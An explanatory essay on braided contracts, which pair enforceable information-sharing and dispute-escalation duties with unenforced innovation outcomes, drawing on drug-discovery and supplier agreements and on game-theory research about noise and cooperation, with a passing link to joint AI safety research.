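# Braided contracts: enforceable information-sharing, unenforced innovation outcomes, and their fit for AI safety cooperation

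## What a braided contract is and the problem it answers

A braided contract is a collaboration agreement that combines duties a court will enforce with expectations it will not. The enforceable duties cover the process of working together, which includes reporting results, opening records, reviewing work jointly and taking disputes to senior managers. The parties rely on trust and self-interest for the outcome of the joint work. For instance, a large drug company and a small biotechnology firm might agree to search for a new medicine together and to report to each other every quarter. Either could sue if its partner refused to report or gave the shared data to a rival, but not over the search's failure to find a medicine.

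Gilson, Sabel and Scott, three law professors at Columbia University, named braided contracts and developed the theory of them. *Contracting for Innovation* (2009) started from supply and research contracts that existing economic theory could not explain. *Braiding* (2010) extended the argument to preliminary agreements and corporate acquisitions, and examined how courts should treat such contracts.

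Braided contracts address a problem that arises when two firms have to invent something together. When they sign, neither firm knows what the product will be, what it will cost or how well it will perform, and neither has the skills to develop it alone. They work out the design in rounds, and each firm's choices depend on what the other has just learned. On the Boeing 787 airliner, for example, one group of suppliers worked on the wing and another on the fuselage. The two structures had to fit together, so a new idea for either could force changes in the other. An ordinary contract specifies a product and a price, but firms in this position can't specify either. Competing developers of frontier AI (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) would face the same problem in joint safety research.

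### Formal and informal enforcement

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, found that even businesses trading ordinary goods often settled disputes without looking at the contract and rarely sued. The finding came from interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and Macaulay warned that the sample, heavy in Wisconsin machinery makers, might mislead. Businesses rarely turned to the law partly because there was little room for honest disagreement about the goods. A buyer could usually test a delivery against an agreed specification, but firms that are inventing something have no such specification.

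Formal enforcement means the sanctions that a court or arbitrator imposes for breach of a legal duty. It requires verifiable facts, meaning facts that a party can prove to the court at acceptable cost. A 2001 supply agreement between the farm-machinery maker Deere and Stanadyne, a maker of fuel-injection parts, did not oblige Deere to buy anything, but any purchase order Deere issued was binding at the specified price. This term is easy to enforce because paperwork shows whether Deere issued an order and for how much.

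Most facts about a collaboration are harder to prove. A judge did not watch the parties work and, as Gilson and colleagues point out, must get the facts from the people who dispute them. Courts can do this because they can penalise anyone who withholds or slants evidence. But compelling disclosure is expensive, so lawyers try to write duties that are cheap to prove. If a seller promises a widget of a stated weight, the court needs only evidence of the weight. If the seller promises a widget "in excellent condition", the court must decide what counts as excellent, and how much the weight matters, before it can consider any evidence.

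In informal enforcement, the parties punish each other without a court, by ending the relationship, damaging the offender's reputation or no longer returning favours. This requires only that the relevant facts be observable, meaning that the parties can see them, even if they couldn't prove them to anyone else. A firm can often tell that its partner is not making its "best efforts" long before it could convince a judge.

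Deere built a programme on judgments of this kind. Twice a year its evaluation teams graded suppliers on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", a composite of initiative, attitude, responsiveness, attention to detail, communication and safety. The grades determined each supplier's level, from "Conditional" to "Partner". Stanadyne's attitude would have been hard to judge at a trial, but Deere's own staff could see it, and Deere was free to place its next order elsewhere.

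Where informal sanctions work, they cost less than litigation and cover conduct that no lawyer could define. They rest partly on calculation, since a cheat loses future business, and partly on character. In the experiments that Gilson and colleagues survey, between 40 and 60 percent of subjects rewarded fair treatment and punished unfair treatment even when they gained nothing by it. Those subjects were individuals, and the findings do not extend easily to firms. Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that an employee who receives an annual bonus before the partner firm can retaliate may cheat that firm, at the employer's eventual expense.

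Some facts are neither verifiable nor observable. In 1999 the drug company Warner-Lambert agreed to fund a much smaller firm, Ligand, to look for compounds that act on estrogen receptors, and kept the right to abandon the project at set points. If Warner-Lambert had walked away, it might have lost faith in the science, found a better prospect in another field, or been feigning disappointment to get cheaper terms. Ligand would have struggled to tell which, let alone prove it.

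### Why uncertainty defeats both

The argument depends on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group. In the chapter *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Knight observed that a businessman who knew the odds could average over many ventures and treat the losses as a fixed cost. An insurer does this with house fires, but nobody can do it for a new kind of aircraft wing, because there are no earlier attempts to average over.

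Drafters who face uncertainty can write precise terms or vague ones. Suppose a seller signs a precise contract to build a custom machine for $5 million, but the machine turns out to cost $7 million to build and to be worth only $6 million to the buyer. Building it would waste $1 million, but the buyer would still gain $1 million from delivery and so will insist on it. They can avoid the waste by renegotiating. If the seller pays the buyer $1.5 million to cancel, each ends up $500,000 better off than if the machine were built.

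But if a contract can be renegotiated, one party can demand better terms once its partner has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. This is called hold-up. Suppose a supplier has spent $10 million on tooling that it could sell elsewhere for $1 million. If the buyer then demands a lower price, the supplier is better off accepting any price that covers its running costs and recovers more than $1 million of its investment, because it would recover only $1 million by walking away. A supplier who expects this will spend less on tooling, or nothing.

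Vague terms let a court use hindsight. The seller could promise to adjust the machine's specifications "in good faith" as costs become clear, and a court reviewing the adjustment later would know things that neither party knew when they signed. But the seller chooses the adjustment, so it will be tempted to pick the one that suits it best and call that good faith. A judge who depends on the parties for the facts may then approve an inferior machine.

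Economists have also proposed deciding in advance who will hold the decisive rights in a later renegotiation, so that the party whose investment matters most can bargain from strength. Gilson and colleagues argue that this works only if the uncertainty ends at some point and the parties can then bargain. During joint innovation, the uncertainty continues. A discovery by one firm forces the other to adjust, which forces the first to adjust again, and the firm that needs protection at one stage may be the one its partner needs protection from at the next. The drafters therefore cannot say at the outset which firm should hold the rights.

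Informal enforcement fails for a different reason. It depends on each party reading the other's conduct correctly. A firm that mistakes an honest objection for cheating will retaliate, its partner will retaliate in turn, and the cycle continues. When confusion is moderate, a forgiving strategy that lets some apparent offences pass stops the cycle. But partners who barely know each other and are attempting something neither has done before may be unable to say what cooperation would look like. Gilson and colleagues argue that forgiveness then no longer stops the cycle, and retaliation destroys the relationship.

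### Buying the partner or contracting with it

When neither the law nor the relationship protects an investment, economists following Oliver Williamson expected one firm to buy the other (vertical integration), because a single owner has nobody to hold up. The textbook case was General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies in the 1920s. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg later showed that their contract was legally unenforceable, which makes it look much more like Deere's arrangement than the textbook account suggests. Williamson's reasoning implied that fast-moving industries should have integrated the most, because they are the most uncertain.

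Gilson and colleagues reported that companies were instead relying more on outside firms. American carmakers had shed many of their component divisions and were copying Japanese rivals that worked closely with outside suppliers. IBM had sold off makers of key components and routinely bought devices it had long insisted on making itself. Many of the younger personal-computer firms made none of their key components, and large drug companies searched for compounds together with start-ups. Gilson and colleagues argue that no company could stay at the front of every field its product drew on, particularly once technical change sped up in the 1980s. Historians and economists who disagree about the causes of this retreat from integration all accept that it happened, but they also disagree about what took integration's place.

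Richard Langlois proposed modular design. If engineers standardise the interfaces between components, a supplier needs to know only the interface. Its equipment can serve many customers, so no single buyer has much power over it. Gilson and colleagues reply that a fixed interface also limits the product's performance. Whoever sets the standard cannot know what is possible in every field, and will set it lower than specialists would if they worked out the design together. Gilson and colleagues cite Clayton Christensen's study of hard disk drives, which found that low-end drives were the only ones whose performance engineers could predict entirely from their modules. A firm that keeps the same interfaces may also end up with an obsolete design.

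Naomi Lamoreaux, Daniel Raff and Peter Temin argue instead that cheaper transport and communication let distant firms form the kind of social ties that once held industrial towns together, and that those ties restrain self-interest without help from a court. This is pure relational contracting, and Gilson and colleagues accept much of it, agreeing that relationships between firms replaced ownership. But it doesn't explain why the firms also write long formal contracts full of committees, reporting duties and dispute procedures. It also relies on repeated dealing, which disciplines partners who can count on many future rounds, but these partners have to produce the innovation early on, before they have that assurance.

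### Trust as a product of the contract

The theory of braided contracts rests on a few examples. The 2009 article collects twelve contracts and analyses three, chosen to illustrate a range: Deere's with Stanadyne, Warner-Lambert's with Ligand, and one under which the manufacturer SCI assembled computers for Apple. It says that these examples frame the theory but do not prove it, and that how far the pattern extends is unknown. The 2010 article calls its main example, a drug-discovery agreement between Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb, a prototype and "not representative". The theory is therefore best read as a hypothesis about why such contracts look as they do.

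Gilson and colleagues' central claim is that firms write contracts to produce trust. Earlier theoretical and experimental work on informal enforcement had treated trust as something the parties already have or lack, and had asked what kind of contract suits the amount they have. By trust, Gilson and colleagues mean confidence that a partner will not exploit one's dependence, and also confidence that the partner can do the work, which a laboratory's record of honest dealing does little to establish.

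In a braided contract, the parties bind themselves to supply certain kinds of information at set intervals and in an agreed degree of detail. Through reports, visits and reviews, each firm learns what the other can do and how it behaves when a plan goes wrong. Each can then observe and interpret conduct that an outsider could not, so informal enforcement starts to work again. This knowledge also makes the partner harder to replace, because a firm would have to study a newcomer from the beginning, and that gives both sides a reason to behave well. The engineers or chemists use the same required meetings to decide what they are making, which settles the substantive terms that the drafters could not have written at the start.

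Courts have a narrow role in a braided contract. They can penalize a firm for flatly refusing to share what it had promised to share, or for secretly passing its partner's information to a competitor, which the authors call "red-faced" cheating. They do not measure how hard anyone tried, and in the early stages either firm is typically free to leave if what it learns is discouraging. The authors call these limited sanctions low-powered and urge courts not to impose heavier ones, which they argue would risk crowding out, the weakening of trust that experimenters had often found when legal sanctions enter a relationship.

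## The enforced duties, clause by clause, in a drug-discovery contract

Gilson and colleagues chose Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb's *Collaboration and License Agreement* (1997) as their prototype. Pharmacopeia, a small company, made "libraries" of chemical compounds, tagged so that its chemists could identify them later. It could test these compounds quickly against a biological target. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug company, could pay for the search and take a promising compound through human trials. According to The Pharma Letter's *BM-S & Pharmacopeia In $40 Million Alliance* (1997), the three-year project concerned two chemokine receptors, proteins through which immune cells receive inflammatory signals, and could be worth about $40 million before royalties.

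The firms had signed a confidentiality agreement in June 1995, before the deal. Seachrist, a trade journalist, reported that a year before the deal Pharmacopeia had announced a molecule that blocked an inflammatory chemokine. The deal is therefore a better example of firms deepening their trust than of firms building it from nothing.

Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb aimed to find an "optimized lead compound" for each receptor, meaning one that met laboratory standards for activity. They disclaimed any guarantee of success and agreed that failing to develop a compound would not be a breach, but they still had many duties about how to conduct the search. Arbitrators would decide disputes the firms could not settle, and could check some of these duties much more easily than others.

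### Plans, reports and open laboratories

The firms worked from a written research plan that they renewed every year. The plan set objectives that matched Bristol-Myers's funding and listed each firm's tasks, and a representative of each firm had to sign and date it. The research term and the first payments did not begin until both had signed the first plan. An arbitrator could easily establish whether a signed plan existed and what tasks it listed. But if the firms could not agree on a plan, an arbitrator would have had no standard for choosing one line of research over another.

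A Research Steering Committee, with three members from each firm, approved the plans and changed them as results came in. It had to meet at least once a quarter, take minutes and record every decision. An arbitrator could use those records to see what the committee had agreed, but not whether its members had argued sincerely. Once the committee determined that each receptor had a lead compound, Bristol-Myers had to pay for research at a higher rate, so its three members were voting on whether their own employer should pay more. The committee set the criteria for a lead compound in advance, which would have made an insincere "no" easier to spot.

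Each firm also had to use "all reasonable efforts", with adequate equipment and sufficiently skilled staff. An arbitrator could count the chemists and check their qualifications, but could not easily tell whether they were giving the project their full attention. Gilson and colleagues suggest that firms use terms like this to set expectations for working together, not to trigger sanctions. That may be what the firms intended, but nothing in this agreement prevents an arbitrator from ruling on the efforts clause.

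The reporting duties were more precise. Each firm had to send the committee a written report of its activities within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and send its partner a reasonably detailed report every six months. It is easy to prove that a report was late, but harder to prove that it was incomplete. Pharmacopeia had to report all its data on the relevant compounds, except for its own screening technology and compounds it had already licensed to others. Bristol-Myers had to report only data "which would be useful for the Research Collaboration", and Bristol-Myers would be the first to judge what was useful. An arbitrator would notice if a whole series of experiments was missing. But a chemist might leave out one discouraging test and say it had seemed irrelevant, which would be very hard to disprove.

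Each firm had to disclose its inventions promptly. Each owned what its own employees invented, and the two jointly owned what they invented together and all patents claiming the active compounds. If a firm applied for a patent on something it had never disclosed, the application and the laboratory notebooks would be strong evidence against it. There would be no such evidence if a scientist had a good idea and kept quiet about it.

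Scientists from either firm could visit the other's laboratories where the research was being done, during business hours and after reasonable notice, and talk informally with the people working there. Both firms had to keep detailed records and give each other reasonable access to the data. A flat refusal would be easy to prove, but stalling would be harder to prove because visits took place "at agreed times" and a reluctant host could keep rejecting the proposed dates. A visiting chemist could often tell whether the hosts were speaking frankly, but no arbitrator could establish it.

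The agreement also barred each firm from disclosing its partner's confidential information, or using it for other purposes, during the agreement and for five years afterwards. Neither firm could recruit the other's employees during the research or for a year after it, and Pharmacopeia could not knowingly work on the same receptors with anyone else. These duties are among the easiest to enforce, since an arbitrator can read, for example, a second contract with a rival. The confidentiality clause was even easier to enforce because a firm that used its partner's information and claimed to have developed the same thing independently had to prove this with documents made at the time.

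### Deadlock and exit

The steering committee's decisions had to be unanimous. If its six members could not agree, the question went to a senior vice president from each firm, and then to Pharmacopeia's chief executive and the president of Bristol-Myers's Pharmaceutical Research Institute. Gilson and colleagues say this last step brought together the two chief executives, but the head of Bristol-Myers had no formal part in it. An arbitrator could check that the firms had referred the question upwards and that the executives had met. The vice presidents also had to try "in good faith" to settle it, which would be much harder to prove. The next section explains why this procedure tends to work anyway.

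If the last two executives failed to agree, Bristol-Myers could end the research on 90 days' notice. It had to fund the work for two more quarters after the one in which it gave notice. It kept its licences to the compounds but still had to pay for them. Pharmacopeia had to supply a final report detailed enough for Bristol-Myers to continue the research alone.

Bristol-Myers could also leave at any time without giving a reason, although Gilson and colleagues write that it could stop funding only after such a deadlock. If it left in the first three years, it had to make a further payment, whose size the firms removed from the public copy, and the whole agreement ended. Bristol-Myers then lost its licences, and Pharmacopeia was free to take the same receptors to a competitor.

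The difference between these two exits gave Bristol-Myers a strong reason to raise its complaints with Pharmacopeia before leaving. This supports the general argument about braided contracts, though it corrects one detail of that argument. But the difference also gave Bristol-Myers a reason to stage a disagreement. Its committee members could have blocked a decision, its executives could have refused to compromise, and the company could then have left with its licences and a full report. Pharmacopeia would have struggled to prove that the disagreement recorded in the minutes was staged.

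Pharmacopeia, by contrast, could end the research only if Bristol-Myers became insolvent or failed to correct a material (serious) breach within 60 days, or within ten business days for a missed payment. Ending the whole agreement on these grounds would generally also end Bristol-Myers's licences. Bristol-Myers could therefore have lost its rights to every compound over a serious, uncorrected failure to report. The trigger fits the definition of low-powered enforcement because it is a provable failure to collaborate as promised, but the penalty is heavy.

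A dispute that the firms could not settle went first to mediation and then to binding arbitration in New York. The three arbitrators had to be independent experts with backgrounds suited to the dispute. They could limit the evidence each side had to produce, and they had a year to finish. These terms probably let a firm prove more kinds of facts at an acceptable cost, since a chemist can tell more quickly than a judge whether a missing test mattered. The agreement set no limit on the damages the arbitrators could award.

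Gilson and colleagues explain why the firms wrote their committee into a binding contract even though much of its work was beyond any arbitrator's reach. They reason backwards from a failed collaboration. The head of the company paying for the research wants the right to withdraw, but wants to use it only when doing so is in the company's interest, and so needs reliable information about what happened in the laboratories. Required reports and recorded decisions provide that information, and arbitrators can use the same records later. The records also reassure the smaller company, Pharmacopeia, which would otherwise have spent the collaboration protecting itself against a sudden withdrawal. Gilson and colleagues admit that this is a "just-so story", a plausible reason for an arrangement that probably developed bit by bit.

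### Options that divide the gains

The steering committee could help the firms find a drug, but it could not settle who would profit from one. Other terms did that, and Gilson and colleagues explain them by imagining the contract without them. Without those terms, each firm would worry more, as the research went better, that the other was about to take the whole gain. Its safest course would be to hide some of its results, both to delay the end of the project and to have something to bargain with. Both firms would therefore become less open as the research succeeded, slowing the project just as it became valuable.

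The firms avoided this by settling the commercial terms at the start. Pharmacopeia gave Bristol-Myers an exclusive worldwide licence to develop and sell the active compounds. In return, Bristol-Myers owed payments at milestones that included the application to begin human trials, the start of the last phase of trials and the first regulatory approval. It also owed royalties on sales, whether or not anyone had patented the drug. Bristol-Myers had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop the compounds, comparable to its efforts on its own compounds of similar value. If it failed to do so, or dropped every compound for a given receptor, Pharmacopeia could cancel the licences for those compounds.

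Most of these terms are easy to verify. An application to a regulator has a date on it, and sales appear in the accounts. Pharmacopeia could send an outside accounting firm to inspect Bristol-Myers's books once a year, and Bristol-Myers had to pay for the inspection if it had underpaid by more than five percent. The effort standard is harder to verify, but arbitrators could at least compare Bristol-Myers's effort with how it treated its own projects. Bristol-Myers also had to report on development every six months in enough detail for Pharmacopeia to monitor it.

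The drafters used an equally simple test for discoveries outside the project. Both firms could try the libraries that Pharmacopeia prepared for the project against other diseases, so both might find a use for the same compound. The compound went to whichever firm identified it first, so an arbitrator needed only to compare two dates. Bristol-Myers then had to reach a series of development milestones on time or lose its licence, though it could buy more time by making part of the next milestone payment early.

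Pharmacopeia's option let it take back its own licences, but if it also needed Bristol-Myers patents, it was entitled only to good-faith negotiation. An arbitrator can check whether the firms met and exchanged offers, but cannot easily determine what a fair price would have been.

Warner-Lambert's 1999 agreement with Ligand shows more clearly how a pair of options can restrain a stronger partner. After 15 months of research, Warner-Lambert could extend the project for three years or let it end. If it extended the project, it gained the rights to the lead compounds and owed milestone payments and royalties. It could still abandon any compound later, but Ligand could then develop that compound with someone else.

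Suppose that the agreed royalty was 10 percent and that Warner-Lambert threatened to drop a promising compound unless Ligand accepted 5. If another drug company would pay 8 percent, Ligand would do better to refuse, and Warner-Lambert would lose a compound it wanted. The closer the outside offer is to the agreed rate, the less Warner-Lambert can gain by threatening. (The percentages are invented, since the published contract does not give the real ones.)

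The protection depends on whether other companies can recognise a good compound. Gilson and colleagues think they usually can by that stage, and that this gets easier with each successful trial. But only about one in five drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so a company that hears Warner-Lambert has dropped a compound will reasonably suspect that something is wrong with it. Ligand's position would be weakest early on, when there is little evidence to show a new partner. It also needed the money sooner than Warner-Lambert did, and a large company with other drugs in development can wait longer. Ligand's right also did not apply if Warner-Lambert was selling the compound for another use or had a competing product.

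### Keeping the search apart from the sale

Options and royalties cannot govern the research itself, because nobody yet knows what product it will produce. By the end of the research, only a few decisions remain uncertain, such as whether to develop a particular compound. The firms can specify in the contract who makes that decision and what it will cost.

Gilson and colleagues add that the two kinds of term must stay separate because the commercial ones would damage the research if they applied to it. Under ordinary contract law, a firm that admits it is having trouble, or asks to change the terms, may give its partner grounds to declare a breach. Chemists who knew this would be guarded in committee, which needs to hear about problems early. The strict commercial terms therefore begin only when candour matters less.

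The separation also has to hold even though the firms know the research will end. In a simple repeated game with a known last round, a selfish player cheats in that round and expects its opponent to do the same, so it has no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gilson and colleagues argue that this does not happen here because neither firm can be sure of the outcome and each still needs the other's work to reach it. The options remove much of the remaining reason to cheat, since each firm already knows what it will get.

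Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers separated research from development, but not completely. The steering committee supervised the research and had no say over later development, which Bristol-Myers paid for and ran. The agreement also included milestone payments for optimized lead compounds found within set numbers of months, which tied money to results during the research. Bristol-Myers probably made a payment for research results under this agreement in 2001. BioCentury's *Pharmacopeia, Bristol-Myers deal* (2001) records a milestone payment for an anti-inflammatory lead compound that had met tests of potency, efficacy and oral absorption.

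If Pharmacopeia missed one of these dates, it lost a payment but did not breach the contract. This is consistent with the theory, because a researcher who reports a setback loses a bonus but does not give the other side a legal claim. It suggests that liability for failure is the main thing to keep out of exploratory work, and that some payment for success does little harm there. A large enough bonus might still tempt a team to oversell a weak compound, which is presumably one reason Bristol-Myers had to be satisfied that a compound met the criteria before it paid the lead-compound milestone.

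### Three contracts from other settings

The three contracts that Gilson and colleagues analysed in 2009 divide enforceable and unenforceable terms in different places.

| Contract | What a party could enforce | What it could not enforce | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deere–Stanadyne (2001), engine parts | Orders that Deere had placed, at the agreed prices | Any general duty to buy or sell; a good supplier rating, which depended partly on "wavelength" | The five-year term ended, but both firms expected a longer relationship |
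| Apple–SCI (1996), computer assembly | Apple's duty to buy 60, 50 and 40 percent of its main logic boards and 40, 40 and 30 percent of its computers from SCI in years one to three | Joint improvement of the products; purchases after year three | Both firms were free to continue or stop |
| Warner-Lambert–Ligand (1999), drug discovery | Research funding, reports, a joint research committee that had to decide unanimously, and royalties | Discovery of a drug; Warner-Lambert's choice of which products to develop | Warner-Lambert could extend after 15 months; Ligand could generally develop compounds that Warner-Lambert dropped |

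The missing duty to buy in the Deere contract looks deliberate. Under their previous agreement, which ran from 1996 to 2001, Deere "shall purchase" parts and Stanadyne "shall supply" them. When the companies renewed their relationship in November 2001, they left Deere with only a duty to negotiate in good faith over new parts, and even that no longer applied if a competitor made a better offer. Stanadyne received a chance to rise in Deere's ratings. By 2008, Deere was asking suppliers who wanted the top rating to score above 92 percent across its five criteria, including one called "wavelength".

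The ratings programme also affected how the two firms shared the savings from certain cost reductions. They split the savings equally while Stanadyne met the programme's requirements, but Deere took all of them if it decided that Stanadyne was no longer globally competitive. Stanadyne could enforce the split in court, but Deere largely judged the facts that determined it.

Apple had just sold SCI a factory in Fountain, Colorado, and its purchase commitment gave SCI enough work to make the factory worth buying. The commitment was easy to enforce. If Apple bought too little in either of the first two years, it had to make up the shortfall in the third or pay SCI's lost profit. But Apple had committed to buy only percentages of what it needed, so SCI bore the risk that Apple's computer sales would fall.

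The two companies also had to design later products together, and a court could not have specified how. SCI's engineers worked with Apple's on plans and prototypes, and production of a new product began only after Apple approved the results. SCI also had to pass on any discounts it received on materials. If SCI kept them, Apple could end the contract at once, unless the lapse was trivial or accidental and SCI promptly repaid the money with interest. Gilson and colleagues suggest that Apple could treat this easily verified behaviour as a sign of how SCI behaved where Apple could not check.

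Neither Deere nor Apple used the paired options found in the drug contracts. Both expected to keep developing products with their suppliers, so they had no single moment at which to divide the gains. They relied on the difficulty of replacing a partner they had come to know. In a drug project, that safeguard stops working once the smaller firm has delivered its compound.

Four chosen examples do not show that firms usually write their contracts this way. Gilson and colleagues took the three in the table from online collections built mostly from filings with the American securities regulator. Companies with registered securities must file their important contracts, so these collections are likely to miss most agreements between private firms. They also warn that any one contract may contain oddities and mistakes by its lawyers. They call the Pharmacopeia agreement a prototype in the sense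 that a robin is a prototypical bird and an ostrich is not. It has the features that define the category, which may not be the features a survey would find most often. Researchers have since examined larger samples, which a later section discusses.

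## How joint decisions and escalation keep disagreement from being mistaken for cheating

Partners who are inventing something will often disagree about how to do it. Suppose a chemist on a joint committee votes against testing a compound because a similar one turned out to be toxic. The other firm sees the vote but not the reason, and may conclude that the chemist is stalling to get better terms for their own firm. Game theorists call this problem noise, meaning a gap between what one side intended and what the other observed. Gilson and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "good idea but what about". The speaker means it as help, but the listener may take it as a refusal to cooperate.

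### What noise does to reciprocity

Researchers usually study noise with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move.

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported on computer tournaments that matched specialists' strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both the first tournament and a larger second one.

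*Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann 2000), a review of the research that followed, illustrates how a single mistake can set off repeated retaliation under tit-for-tat. Suppose firms A and B both use tit-for-tat, and in round three B misreads A's cooperation as a defection. In round four B retaliates, while A still cooperates because B cooperated in round three. In round five A retaliates and B returns to cooperation. The firms then take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts the pattern, possibly leaving both defecting at once.

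In *When in Doubt* (1991), which Gilson and colleagues cite on this point, Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran a computer tournament like Axelrod's but added noise, so that players could not monitor each other reliably. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. Generosity helps because a player who lets an apparent offence pass does not start a quarrel over a misreading.

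Noise did less damage in other simulations. Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding each move, and tit-for-tat still won. Hoffmann also describes simulations in which populations of strategies evolved under 5 or 12.5 percent noise without uncooperative strategies taking over. The harm from noise therefore depends on how common it is and which other strategies are present.

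Generosity also makes a firm easier to exploit. Suppose a firm retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row. If it misreads its partner's moves 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will misread two given moves in a row only 0.25 percent of the time. But a partner who works out the rule can cheat every second round and never face retaliation. Hoffmann describes this as a trade-off between keeping cooperation going despite errors and resisting exploitation.

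### How people respond to noise

Unlike computer strategies that follow fixed rules, people can adjust. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In the main version, the computer reversed each player's chosen move one time in eight. Players saw their partner's resulting move, but not whether the partner had intended it.

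Players were much slower to retaliate when a defection might have been an accident. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating.

This patience worked less well once errors became frequent. In the version that rewarded cooperation most, players cooperated 78 percent of the time with no errors and 82 percent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, but only 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. The experimenters had told the players the error rate, but a firm working with a new partner on a new kind of drug has no such figure, so it can't work out how forgiving to be.

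Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested whether generosity could offset the effects of noise on cooperation. Participants decided how many coins to give a preprogrammed partner, which gave back either the number it had received in the previous round or one more. Noise reduced cooperation when the partner matched the participant, but one extra coin was enough to offset this effect.

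Van Lange and colleagues argue that people readily misread bad outcomes because they tend to blame another person's behaviour on character or intention, even when circumstances caused it, and pay closer attention when the behaviour has hurt them. A late report therefore looks like evasion even if a broken machine caused the delay. They also cite earlier research which found that groups cooperate substantially less with each other than individuals do, so two companies may find noise harder to handle than these participants did.

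Firms often have to judge a partner by results, which adds another source of error. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which random variation in the payoffs could mislead players about what their partner had done, and cooperation fell. Similarly, a drug company whose partner has found no compounds after a year cannot tell from that result alone whether the partner did poor work or had bad luck.

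### The contract referee mechanism

Firms can also reduce the noise itself, so that they need less generosity. Gilson and colleagues argue that the committees and dispute procedures in innovation contracts do this. They call the arrangement the contract referee mechanism, and it combines information exchange, joint decisions and referral of disputes to a representative of each firm.

The parties exchange information before any dispute arises. Warner-Lambert and Ligand, for instance, had to disclose to each other any background technology relevant and helpful to their research plan, and to report monthly on the compounds they were studying. In the Apple contract, SCI had to share all its production costs and Apple had to share its marketing forecasts. If the chemist's firm has already circulated the toxicity results, the partner's chemists can check whether those results justify the "no" vote.

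The objection then goes before a joint committee. The committee's decisions usually have to be unanimous, so the other members cannot outvote the chemist. They have to answer the objection, persuade the chemist to withdraw it, or change the plan. The chemist has to defend the objection to people who know the science. They will see it as sincere if it leads to a better experiment, but will start to suspect a pretext if it changes each time someone answers it.

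Unanimity also gives the members a reason to watch one another. If one person's neglect can hold up the whole team, colleagues, including those from the same firm, will press that person to do the work. Gilson and colleagues connect this to Macaulay's observation that sales staff want their own company to perform because they are the ones who face angry customers.

If the committee cannot agree, the question goes to more senior managers. Apple and SCI, for example, each named one manager to handle daily operations, and disputes those two could not settle moved up through both companies' hierarchies and then back down. The senior managers are only loosely "referees", since each works for one of the firms. But they took no part in the original dispute, and they can ask their own staff questions that the other firm could not.

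A referee can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone retaliates, or expose real cheating and arrange a quick remedy, which makes the injured firm less likely to overreact. Each firm also learns how its partner handles a dispute and can use that to interpret the next one.

Most disagreements should never reach senior managers. Gilson and colleagues argue that these managers are unlikely to think well of subordinates who send them problems, because solving problems is the subordinates' job. A committee member tempted to block a decision for tactical reasons must expect to defend the tactic to an impatient superior. A member with a weak objection will probably drop it. If referrals are rare as a result, the managers can also infer from each one that someone thought the issue was worth the annoyance.

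People outside the two firms could not reliably tell cheating from bad luck. Gilson and colleagues cite Robinson and Stuart's conclusion that reputation among biotechnology companies helps to enforce vague promises such as "best efforts", but doubt that reputation can do so much, because most drug searches fail anyway and an outsider who hears of a failure will reasonably blame bad luck. The two firms' own scientists can judge better because they have seen the experiments.

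### What an unused veto reveals

A unanimity rule lets either firm stop the project, and Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that this usually makes hold-up worse. They argue that firms that fear exploitation still accept the rule partly because a partner that could exploit its veto, but doesn't, credibly signals that it means to cooperate.

A partner's "yes" is a credible sign of its intentions only if it could have gained something from a veto. When Bristol-Myers's committee members accepted a lead compound, they committed their employer to paying more for research, so their "yes" revealed something about the company's intentions. A vote to buy a routine piece of equipment reveals much less. Even a "yes" that gives up an advantage is imperfect evidence, since a calculating partner could give way on small matters to build trust before exploiting a large one.

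Words alone are weaker evidence than votes of this kind. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could announce their intended moves in a repeated game where some moves went wrong by accident. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating paid well and reduced cooperation when it paid less. The researchers concluded that such messages help only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

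Members of a joint committee can check a partner's explanation against shared data and earlier votes, so the firms don't have to rely on talk alone. Arechar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation rose when players could see what their partners had intended. The committee's records bring firms closer to that situation, though they give only indirect evidence of intentions.

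This evidence supports the mechanism only indirectly. The experiments show that noise damages cooperation and that people can limit the damage, but the players were not employees answering to managers. The contracts show that firms set up committees and referral procedures, but not how often committee members misread each other or how many quarrels the executives resolved. Minutes and interviews from many alliances would be better evidence, especially if some of those alliances had no joint committee.

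### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much a review procedure could matter. Suppose two firms meet every quarter for three years, and each firm has a 5 percent chance of misreading the other at each meeting. That makes 24 opportunities for error. If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is 0.95^24, or about 29 percent.

Now suppose the committee and the executives catch four in five misreadings before either firm retaliates. The chance of an uncorrected misreading falls to 1 percent each time, and the chance of getting through all three years without one rises to 0.99^24, or about 79 percent. If they catch only half, that chance is about 54 percent.

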